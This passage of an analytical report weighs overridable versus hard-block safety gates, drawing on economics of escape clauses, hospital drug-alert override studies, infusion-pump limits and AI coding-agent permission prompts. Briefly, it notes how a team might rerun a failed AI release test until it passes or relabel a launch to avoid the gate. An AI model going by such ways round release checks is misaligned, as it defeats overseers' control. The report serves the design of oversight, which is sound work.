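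Now suppose that 30 per cent of stopped releases are unacceptable, and that the reviewer overrides the gate for 80 per cent of the acceptable ones and 20 per cent of the unacceptable ones. Out of 100 stopped releases, the reviewer lets through 56 acceptable ones and six unacceptable ones. Overrides are then worthwhile only while L is below about 9.3 times C.

That limit is C multiplied by two ratios. The first, a/b, measures the reviewer's skill and equals 4 here. The second, (1 − p)/p, is the number of good releases the gate stops for each bad one, which is about 2.3. A reviewer who can't tell good models from bad ones has a skill ratio of 1, however often they override, so the limit falls to 2.3 times C.

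The reviewer in this example still holds back 14 good models to catch 24 bad ones. If L is less than about 0.58 times C, the company would do better to release everything and treat the failed test as a notice. With these numbers, an overridable gate is the best design when L is between about 0.58 and nine times C. Above that range, the company should use a hard block.

### Launch pressure and faulty tests

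The best design can change without any change in the stakes. The table varies one or two numbers at a time.

| | p | a | b | Appropriate overrides | Overrides beat a hard block while L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 90% | 9.3 × C |
| Launch pressure | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 79% | 3.7 × C |
| Faulty test | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 97% | 36 × C |
| Faulty test and launch pressure | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 94% | 14.4 × C |
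| Accurate test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 1 × C |

A reviewer who badly wants to launch is more willing to believe that a bad model is fine, which raises b. Pressure probably raises a as well, but a is already high and cannot go above 1. If b rose to 0.5, the limit would fall to 4.7 times C, about half its previous value, even if the reviewer released every good model.

A test that wrongly fails good models lowers p, because a smaller share of the releases it stops are bad. This makes overrides much more attractive, provided the reviewer can recognise a good model without the faulty test. But a manager under launch pressure has a strong incentive to call the test faulty. If the manager believes p is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, a loss of 30 times C will look acceptable although it is more than three times the true limit. Someone with no stake in the launch should estimate p, preferably before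 the model fails the test.

In the last row of the table, half of the overrides are mistakes even though the reviewer is as skilled as in the starting case, because the gate now stops few good models for the reviewer to correctly release. A company that fixes a poor test should therefore reconsider whether anyone still needs the power to override it.

### Where the model breaks down

The most useful number in the model is q, but nobody knows it for rare releases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that more than 60 per cent of overrides are appropriate, a company would need six appropriate overrides in a row. Raising that threshold from 60 to 95 per cent would require 59 in a row, and raising it to 99 per cent would require 299. At four overrides a year, 299 would take about 75 years, and the models, tests and reviewers would all have changed long before then. A company can therefore check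 its reviewers' skill fairly quickly at low-stakes gates, but not at the gates where that skill matters most.

People also disagree about L. Two executives might agree on every other value, but one puts L at five times C and the other at 5,000 times. The first would allow overrides if more than 83 per cent were appropriate, and the second would require more than 99.98 per cent. Their company bears most of C, while strangers may bear most of L, so the company will be too willing to allow overrides if it counts only its own losses.

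If L has no upper bound, only perfect accuracy would justify allowing overrides. But an unbounded loss would also rule out releasing a model that passes the gate, because that model still carries some small risk. Anyone who uses this decision model therefore has to put a finite figure on the harm. A rough figure is often enough, because the designer only needs to know which side of the limit it falls on.

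The model also holds p fixed. But as the flood-plain example suggested, a team that expects an override may skip a safeguard it would otherwise have built, so allowing overrides can raise the number of bad models that reach the gate. A designer can reduce this problem by making overrides burdensome for the person who grants them.

### Putting a price on exceptions

Economists and political scientists call a rule of this kind an escape clause. Someone may break the rule if they accept a penalty, so they do it only when they have a lot to gain.

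In the earlier example of a missing safeguard, the chief executive overrode the gate because the expected harm of 5 units was less than the 8 units that a delay would lose. Suppose that the chief executive also loses 4 units for each override, perhaps by forfeiting a bonus. An override would now mean a total loss of 9 units, so the chief executive would choose the delay, and the team builds the safeguard to avoid a delay. If an emergency raises the loss from delay to 20 units, the chief executive can still accept the penalty and release the model. A hard block would have given the team the same incentive but prevented the release in the emergency.

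Lohmann (1992) worked out a version of this idea for monetary policy, which Mihov and Sibert (2002) summarise and criticise in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*. Governments are tempted to raise output through surprise inflation, but people come to expect it, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. A strict rule of zero inflation removes the temptation, but it also stops the central bank from responding to an economic shock. Lohmann proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and letting the government overrule that person if it accepts a penalty. The government would accept the penalty only in a severe shock, and the threat of being overruled is enough to make the central banker respond to one. Lohmann showed that this arrangement does better than a fully independent central banker, whether that person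 shares society's preferences or is stricter on inflation.

An AI company could copy this by appointing a safety officer who is stricter than the chief executive, and letting the chief executive overrule the officer but only with a penalty for doing so. But the officer, like the central banker, would often give way before being overruled. The company's log might then show few overrides even if the chief executive prevailed in every difficult case, so it should also record when the officer backs down.

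Lohmann's result requires the government to be able to choose exactly how strict the central banker is and how large the penalty for an override is, an ability Mihov and Sibert call implausible. The public must also believe that the government would override the central banker in a crisis but not at other times. British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited period in "extreme economic circumstances", but people can disagree about what counts as extreme, and an opportunistic government could use the power in a milder slump. A release policy that allows overrides in "exceptional" cases has the same weakness.

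Mihov and Sibert propose a committee instead, with no power to override it. Its members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. Some care only about inflation, while others would like to raise output, and the public can't tell in advance which are which. A new member who wants to raise output has a reason to vote for zero inflation at first, to gain a reputation for toughness, but that reputation is less likely to be worth protecting when the shock is large. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation at zero in normal times and allow some in a crisis, without anybody having to define a crisis. A release board with staggered terms and public votes might behave similarly, but only if its members cared about their reputation for strictness.

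The penalty for an exception also has to fall on the person who decides to make it. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied countries that fix their exchange rate but may change it under stress. He found that a loss to society as a whole would not make the policymaker follow the best rule. The penalty has to hurt the policymaker without hurting everyone else. His example is a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. By the same reasoning, a fine paid by a company's shareholders may do little to restrain an executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

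Even a well-chosen penalty for overriding a rule can fail. In Obstfeld's model, where a government is penalized for devaluing its currency, workers who expect a devaluation ask for higher wages. Higher wages reduce employment, which gives the government more reason to devalue, so the expectation can help cause the devaluation. Under the same penalty, a country may rarely devalue, or it may do much worse than if its exchange rate could never change.

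Something similar could happen with a release gate. In the example, a penalty of 4 units was enough to deter an override when one safeguard was missing. If every team expects an override and skips its safeguards, the expected harm might rise to 12 units and the loss from delay to 20. Even with the penalty, overriding would then total 16 units, less than the loss from delay, so the chief executive would release the model, as the teams expected. Checks during development would help by keeping missing safeguards from piling up before launch.

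### How high the price should be

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. In each period, industries put an unpredictable amount of pressure on their government to raise barriers. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement and cooperation ends. An escape clause lets that government accept a penalty, raise its barriers for a while and then return to the agreement. The other country tolerates this because it may later want to do the same.

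The size of the penalty determines what a government does. Suppose a country would lose 10 units by leaving the agreement for good. If the penalty is 4, the country obeys when it would gain 1 unit by breaking the agreement, but accepts the penalty and escapes when the gain is 6 or 15. If the penalty is half a unit, it escapes every time, and the agreement achieves very little. If the penalty is 12, it obeys when the gain is 1 or 6, but leaves for good when the gain is 15, because it loses less by leaving than by accepting the penalty. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that an agreement with a moderate penalty lasts longer than one that allows no exceptions, and achieves more cooperation than one with almost no penalty for exceptions. They also argue that countries sign more readily when they know they can escape.

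Their evidence comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A country that used its escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation, and governments invoked the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They had used anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. Those rules let them tax imports sold at unfairly low prices without compensating exporters. The comparison is rough, because the escape clause also required stronger proof of injury, but negotiators at the time believed that the threat of compensation or retaliation was driving countries to other methods. In the talks that created the World Trade Organization, they removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of a country's use of the clause and banned one of the most popular alternatives.

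In an AI company, amending a release test is often easier than overriding it. If an override requires a public report and costs the chief executive a bonus, while a change to the test requires only a meeting, the company will change the test. Whoever sets the requirements and penalties for an override therefore has to make amending the test at least as burdensome when a model is waiting for release.

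The trade result holds only if governments cannot foresee the pressure they will face and everyone can see that they have accepted the penalty. A secret override fails the second condition, so it cannot show that the company still intends to follow the rule. The result also depends on countries being able to resume cooperating afterwards, which is a reasonable assumption for tariffs but not for a release that causes irreversible harm. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties have mostly lacked temporary escape clauses, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer surprises at home over weapons than over trade. Another possible explanation, which they do not test, is that even a short breach of an arms treaty can do lasting damage.

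### Reasons that nobody else can check

Requiring people to give something up for an exception is most useful when the person asking knows something that others cannot verify. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studied this problem through a person planning how much to save. The person will learn later how urgently they need money, so they want some freedom, but they also know they will be tempted to overspend. The paper found that the best plan includes a minimum level of savings and, under a condition that many common patterns of need satisfy, consists only of that minimum, with complete freedom to save more.

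The minimum exists because some requests are too large for any genuine need to justify. Allowing them would let the person give in to temptation without adding any useful flexibility. The minimum rises as the temptation gets stronger.

In the paper's simplest case, the need is either ordinary or urgent, and the tempted person gives the future only a fraction of the weight it deserves. If that fraction is no larger than the ordinary need divided by the urgent one, the person should have no choice. Suppose someone gives the future half its proper weight. If an urgent need is 1.5 times as strong as an ordinary one, the ratio is two-thirds, so a fixed rule is best. If it is three times as strong, the ratio is one-third, and some freedom is worth having. For a release gate, an executive's bias justifies a hard block only if it is large compared with how much the genuine reasons for an exception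 vary from case to case.

Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility*, later corrected two results in the original paper. That paper had ruled out some penalties that only waste resources, but they showed that the best plan can include such a penalty, even for the person with the most urgent need. This makes the plan more like an escape clause, since a person with a good reason may still face a penalty.

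The trade-off depends on the reasons being private. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could observe and verify the reasons, the parties could write them into the rule and avoid the temptation. For example, anyone with the test results can check whether a new model is more secure than the one it replaces, so the rule can cover that case without an override.

Some reasons are hard but possible to check. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit that reveals what the biased decision-maker knows. If the audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause, which allows exceptions after an audit. This rule would suit a claim that a test was misconfigured, because another team can rerun the test. It would not have helped much with Anthropic's biological threshold, where even a long laboratory trial left the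 answer unclear.

### Four disputed facts

Theory can show which facts matter for a given gate, but it can't supply them. People who disagree about overrides mostly disagree about four of them:

1. **Whether overrides are sound.** This is q in the model. Hospital researchers have measured it by asking independent reviewers to judge clinicians' decisions, and a low figure would rule out overrides wherever a false pass is much worse than a false block.
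2. **What removing the override does.** The model assumes that a blocked release simply waits, at a cost of C. Supporters of hard blocks expect people to prepare better when there is no way round the gate. Their opponents expect hidden workarounds and delays that do more harm than anyone planned for.
3. **Whether written reasons help.** Having to write a justification is about the lowest price a designer can put on an override. It is worth having if it discourages bad overrides more than good ones, but people may just type whatever gets them past the screen.
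4. **Whether the gate can be trusted.** If the measurement is wrong, a hard block enforces the mistake, and the person who can see that it is wrong has no power to act.

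## How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Prescribing software records each warning and what the clinician did next, so researchers can review the patients' notes and judge whether an override was sound.

### What sets off an alert

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs, age and kidney test results. If the combination matches a rule, a warning appears before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning.

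Many warnings are irrelevant because the record is out of date or leaves out something the doctor knows. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found both problems when they studied overrides in six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. Doctors who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another got a warning about giving both, because the old order was still open when they signed the new one. In 89 of 99 overrides of paracetamol allergy warnings, the recorded allergy was to paracetamol combined with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, so paracetamol may not have caused the reaction.

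Commercial software has probably made this worse. Early studies came largely from hospitals that wrote and adjusted their own rules, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A 2009 law then encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic records, and most now use vendors' rules, which are less tailored to local conditions. When Brigham and Women's replaced its own system with a commercial one in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

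### Override rates

The range of 49 to 96 per cent mentioned earlier comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), in which van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers. Only nine reported override rates, and those nine covered different kinds of warning. At one hospital, doctors overrode 93 per cent of low-level interaction warnings but only 27 per cent of high-level overdose warnings.

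Fourteen years later, the range had barely changed. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates from 46 to 96 per cent across 23 studies.

Override rates also differ between clinicians. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 warnings about drugs and kidney function. The 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 of these warnings overrode 90.5 per cent of them, while the other 544 averaged 70 per cent. Computer logs can miss some overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers noticed that many doctors obeyed a warning and then ordered the same drug again, so they counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override.

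Even with override rates this high, the warnings seem to do some good. A warning that doctors override nine times out of ten still changes one order in ten, and the changed orders may include those that would have harmed a patient. AHRQ's reviewers found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. The true effect is probably smaller than that count implies, because most of the studies were weak. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies.

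### How reviewers judged the overrides

To decide whether an override was appropriate, researchers usually write criteria for each type of alert, based on published guidelines and clinical experience. Reviewers, often pharmacists, then apply the criteria to patients' records. They tend to agree. In the studies Poly and colleagues collected, agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

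The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in three American studies. The outpatient figures come from 600 overrides between 2009 and 2011, the inpatient figures from a three-year study at a 793-bed teaching hospital, and the intensive care figures from 2,448 overrides at Brigham and Women's Hospital.

| Type of alert | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
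| Drug allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | not studied |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| Dose | not studied | not studied | 44% |
| All types in the study | 53% | about 60% | 82% |

The overall figures combine alert types with very different results. Among inpatients, nearly all overrides of allergy warnings were sound, but almost none of the overrides of kidney warnings were. Overriding is worthwhile when q/(1 − q) exceeds L/C. For allergy warnings, this holds as long as wrongly giving a drug does less than about 28 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one. For kidney warnings, it holds only if wrongly blocking a drug does more than 44 times as much harm as wrongly giving one. A single policy for all alerts would therefore be badly wrong for one of these two types.

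Even for the same type of alert, the share of overrides judged appropriate can vary widely. For kidney alerts, it runs from 2.2 per cent among inpatients to 87.5 per cent in intensive care. An earlier study at Brigham and Women's helps to explain the gap. From 2009 to 2011, when the hospital still used its own carefully adjusted rules, reviewers approved of only 27 per cent of kidney overrides in intensive care. The 87.5 per cent figure came after the hospital moved to commercial software, whose warnings were worse, so more overrides were appropriate even if doctors' judgment had not improved. Half of the later overrides were of warnings about potassium or magnesium, which the old rules did not issue and the researchers considered clinically insignificant.

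In an extreme case, a study of hospital inpatients in 2017 and 2018 found that over one year clinicians overrode all 42,195 kidney warnings that advised changing a drug's dose or avoiding the drug. Reviewers checked a random sample of 300 warnings of each kind and judged the override appropriate for 90.5 per cent of the dose warnings and 76.5 per cent of the warnings to avoid a drug. Most of these warnings should never have appeared, so even a 100 per cent override rate does not on its own show bad judgment.

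But a high share of appropriate overrides does not show good judgment, because someone who overrode every one of those warnings without reading it would have had the same share. These clinicians were as likely to override a good warning as a bad one, which is a skill ratio of 1 in the earlier decision model.

When warnings are good, doctors may override few of them but be wrong in most of those cases. In intensive care at Brigham and Women's, doctors overrode only 2.3 per cent of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers approved of just three of the 21 overrides they examined. That is a high error rate among overrides, but doctors had heeded nearly all the warnings of that type. To measure skill, reviewers would also have to examine the warnings that doctors heeded.

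The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on who reviews them. Poly and colleagues list two outpatient studies of interaction warnings from the same three years, one with 12 per cent of overrides judged appropriate and the other with 68 per cent. The second, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, covers warnings that remained after a screen to remove unimportant ones, and its 496 overrides came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Both choices would normally lower the share of appropriate overrides. Stricter criteria in the first study may explain part of the gap, so close agreement within one team does not guarantee that another team would reach the same verdicts.

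### Harm after a bad override

Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined whether reviewers' judgments of overrides were related to patient harm. All five found more harm after overrides judged inappropriate.

In an intensive care study at Brigham and Women's, patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and researchers searched their records for injuries that matched the original warning. The people who judged the injuries did not know whether the override had been rated appropriate. They found 16.5 definite or possible injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides as for appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care.

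There are two reasons to be cautious about the sixfold figure. First, something other than the drug could have caused 52 of the 56 injuries. Many were a lengthening of the QT interval, a change in heart rhythm that shows up on a monitor and raises the risk of cardiac arrest. Second, reviewers used the patient's QT interval before treatment to decide whether some overrides were appropriate. A patient who started with a long interval was therefore more likely to have an override marked as wrong and to have a long interval later, whatever the drug did. The comparison supports the reviewers' verdicts, but it can't show how much of the harm the overrides caused.

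The study found no injury after about five in six inappropriate overrides, so a doctor who learns only from results will usually see a bad override end well. NASA's managers had the same experience with the Shuttle's O-rings. This pattern is a good reason to judge a decision by what the person knew at the time.

### Fatigue or good sense?

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, a term that covers different mechanisms. Clinicians may receive so many warnings that they cannot pick out the useful ones, or they may grow so used to a particular warning that they stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both ideas in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

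Their data covered three and a half years and included 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats for the same patient within the same year.

Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent for each extra reminder per visit, and by a further 10 per cent for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six new reminders, tracked from their launch, did not steadily decline, which counts against the idea that clinicians simply get used to them. The study provided little evidence about drug warnings, because clinicians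 accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them from the start.

These results are consistent with alert overload, but also with clinicians sensibly dismissing alerts. A doctor who has already decided that a patient tolerates a drug learns nothing from the same warning a month later. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts and could not tell whether a clinician had ignored a useful one.

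A better test is whether clinicians still heed good warnings among bad ones. In intensive care at Brigham and Women's, they sometimes did. They overrode 97 per cent of kidney warnings but obeyed almost all the warnings about older patients, which the researchers thought were probably the most specific to the patient. An early study in van der Sijs and colleagues' review found a similar pattern, though a weaker one. Doctors overrode 68 per cent of all warnings about doses for patients with kidney disease, but 48 per cent of the correct ones.

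Overriding nearly half of the correct warnings is still a poor result, and good judgement cannot explain all of it. In a survey in the same review, 22 per cent of British general practitioners admitted overriding interaction warnings without checking them. Clinicians overrode all 42,195 kidney warnings, including the useful ones, and four of the five injuries that reviewers found in their sample followed inappropriate overrides.

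One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no alert fatigue, because staff did not rely on alerts they considered ineffective. Ignoring a whole category of warnings saves time and may be right in most cases, but it means staff also ignore the warnings in that category that are correct. Asking clinicians to try harder would do little to fix this. Removing the useless warnings would help, whether clinicians ignore alerts out of fatigue or because they consider them ineffective.

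### Permission requests from AI coding agents

Software developers now face a similar stream of warnings. An AI coding agent can edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and many agents ask permission first. Like a clinician who sees an alert, the developer has to decide whether to let something through, but approving a request is not quite an override because the command has not failed a test.

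Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure, like a hospital's override rate, doesn't show how often users decide correctly. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

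Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more requests. The command was dangerous every time, so good judgement cannot explain the decline. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the result is more direct evidence of inattention than most of the hospital studies provide.

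Other researchers describe how the habit forms. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show the code inside the script. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 users. Only three said they read requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them.

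*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the user trusts the agent, which is a problem for any tool that learns from past approvals which actions to allow in future.

However, users reject 39 per cent of the work plans that Anthropic's agent presents. Plans come up less often than commands and require a real decision about the work. The release of a major new model is more like a plan, and a company's leaders are unlikely to approve one by reflex. Minor product updates could set off gates many times a week, so the 97 per cent figure is a more relevant warning for them.

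### Reviewing overrides of release gates

To find out whether people override AI release gates well, a company would need independent reviewers to judge every override using only the evidence available at the time. The reviewers should not know how the override turned out, since most bad overrides may do no visible harm.

The reviewers should also receive cases where the decision-maker upheld the block, with the decision removed from the file. They could then estimate how often the decision-maker overrides when a release is acceptable and how often when it is not. If they saw only the overrides, they could judge 90 per cent of them correct for someone who approved everything at a badly designed gate, but only 14 per cent for a careful person at a good gate.

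Hiding the decision from reviewers is harder for AI releases than in a hospital, because everyone knows whether a famous model came out. Reviewers could give their verdict before the company announces anything, or start with minor updates that outsiders never hear about. They would also need to agree on criteria in advance and judge each case independently. Pharmacists can take many of these criteria from published guidelines, but reviewers of AI releases would have to write more of their own. If two reviewers often disagreed, the company would learn that its gate lacks a clear standard, which is useful to know before debating who should be able to override it.

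If reviewers approved of 82 out of 100 overrides for minor updates, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. With only ten overrides and the same approval rate, it would be about 24. But a good record on minor updates would not justify overrides at a gate for biological weapons, because how often overrides are right can vary widely with the type of alert. In the inpatient study, clinicians at a single hospital were right in 98 per cent of their overrides for one type of alert and 2 per cent for another.

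## What happened when hospitals removed the override

When clinicians override too many warnings, a hospital can remove the override. Researchers in Philadelphia tried this in 2006 for one dangerous drug combination. Their block changed prescribing far more than the hospitals' usual safeguard did, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because some patients were not getting drugs they needed.

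### The Philadelphia trial

The drugs were warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania, who led the trial, called this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The interaction was therefore a fairer test of a hard block than most kidney warnings would have been.

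Strom and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them doctors in training, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist continued to phone anyone who ordered both drugs for the same patient. In the other group, a window appeared and the computer would not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the prescriber could get past the block by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacy.

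The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". Powers defines a hard stop as one that only a third party can lift, so this was a hard stop for doctors who had to phone and a soft stop for those who could enter the accepted reason themselves.

The trial counted an alert as successful if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) in the group with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the block changed roughly 85 orders. The comparison may slightly overstate the block's effect, because if a pharmacist in the control group phoned after 15 minutes and talked the doctor out of the order, the alert would probably not have counted as a success.

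But four patients in the group with the block had to wait for drugs they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. In an editorial on the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital still worried, because this antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. He thought going without it was riskier for those patients than taking both drugs.

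Strom explained that the prescribers probably got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacy. By the trial's measure, each delay would presumably have counted as a success, since nobody reordered the drug within ten minutes.

The ethics board had thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It approved the trial on the condition that the researchers watch for harm and stop early if they found any. Without that condition, the researchers might have published the fourfold improvement and missed the delays.

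The block changed about 21 orders for every delay. If one of these delays is as bad as a serious bleed, the block did more good than harm only if more than one in 21 of the combinations it prevented would have caused such a bleed. The trial can't settle that, because its main result was about orders rather than bleeding. There were also only four delays, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 per cent of alerts.

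The hospitals dropped the block but kept the pharmacists' calls, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). About 300 of their patients a year continued to receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### Thirty-two studies of hard stops

A 2018 review by Powers and colleagues covered 32 studies of hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Some hospitals had fewer blood clots among trauma patients or fewer allergic reactions to drugs. Others ordered fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

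Only four of the 32 studies compared a hard stop with a soft one, so the rest provide little evidence of what removing the override adds. The hard stop worked better in three of the four. The fourth study tested a reminder to renew orders for physically restraining a patient. Both versions worked better than no reminder, but the hard stop worked no better than the soft one. Doctors have little reason to resist such a reminder, so the soft stop may have achieved everything a hard stop could.

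None of the four comparisons, including the three favourable ones, measured the most important result, which is how many patients came to harm under each design. Only one looked at an outcome of care, and it found that blocking duplicate laboratory tests saved more money than warning about them.

Later research has not filled that gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* still cites the four delays in Philadelphia as its example of harm from a nearly hard stop. It also describes an alert meant to shorten the course of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. More surgical wounds became infected after the alert was introduced, though the timing doesn't prove that the alert caused the increase. If it did, a hard stop would probably have led to even more infections, because more surgeons would have followed a bad rule.

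### How staff get round a hard stop

Ten of the studies in the Powers review reported what users thought, and in three of them staff disliked the hard stops and found ways to avoid them. One common method is to enter false data. Suppose that a hospital's software accepts an order for a scan only if the patient's pain score is at least seven:

1. A doctor thinks the patient needs the scan, but the patient rates the pain at five.
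2. The doctor enters five and the software blocks the order.
3. Nobody who could grant an exception is easy to reach, so the doctor changes the five to a seven. The software can check the number but not the patient, so the order goes through.
4. The log now shows that the order met the rule, with no override for anyone to review.
5. The next doctor reads the seven and may prescribe a stronger painkiller than the patient needs.

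If the doctor could have overridden the block, the record would have kept the true score and shown that someone had made an exception. A hard stop can therefore leave a hospital with less accurate information than a soft stop, even though the hospital's compliance figures will look better.

In one study in the review, the researchers suspected that staff were entering wrong values to stay below the level that triggered a hard stop. In another, a hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a standard note. Doctors recorded it no more often than before, and some said they avoided the standard note. In a third, doctors had to complete a pain assessment that they considered useless. Many completed it as quickly as they could, even when that produced inaccurate or contradictory records.

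These findings don't give a reliable rate of workarounds, because a successful false entry looks the same as a true one. Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops credited involving users, redesigning the alerts several times and responding quickly to complaints. The rarity of hard stops may also have helped, according to one study. AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) summarises similar advice to include doctors and pharmacists in the decision to introduce a hard stop.

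An AI company could see the same behaviour. A team whose model narrowly fails a test could rerun the test with different prompts until the model passes, or call the launch a preview so that the gate for public release does not apply.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, use both kinds of stop. The hospital loads each pump with a drug library that lists limits for each drug. A nurse can confirm a dose that exceeds a soft limit and continue, but if the dose exceeds a hard limit, the nurse has to change it or leave the library and run the pump in basic mode, which has no dose limits.

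*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians overrode 92.9 per cent of soft-limit alerts and 97.8 per cent of warnings about a sudden large change in the rate. Hard limits produced far fewer alerts than either but accounted for 68 per cent of the 425,898 "good catches", or alerts that led someone to reprogram the pump.

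The 68 per cent figure is uncertain because Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, counted every attempt to exceed a hard limit as a good catch, even though the nurse could have switched to basic mode afterwards. They also could not check whether the original dose was a mistake. The high override rates are easier to trust, since AHRQ PSNet's *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (2019) describes a separate study in which clinicians overrode most alerts whatever the type of pump.

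Clinicians ran 542,051 infusions in basic mode, about 4 per cent of the total and nearly twice the number that hit a hard limit. Hospitals with more hard-limit alerts were no more likely to use basic mode, so the data don't support the idea that clinicians used it to escape the limits.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* suggests another reason. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit used basic mode for 11 to 16 per cent of infusions, partly because the library did not include many of the fluids they were giving. To give these routine fluids, they had to bypass the library and lost the protection of all its limits.

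Over more than 370,000 infusions in the same unit, hard limits stopped 160 attempted overdoses, some of them between seven and 29 times the maximum dose. Nurses changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after soft warnings, about 13 times as many, but only the hard limits guaranteed that nobody could dismiss an alert for an extreme dose and continue within the drug library.

### When a hard stop is worth having

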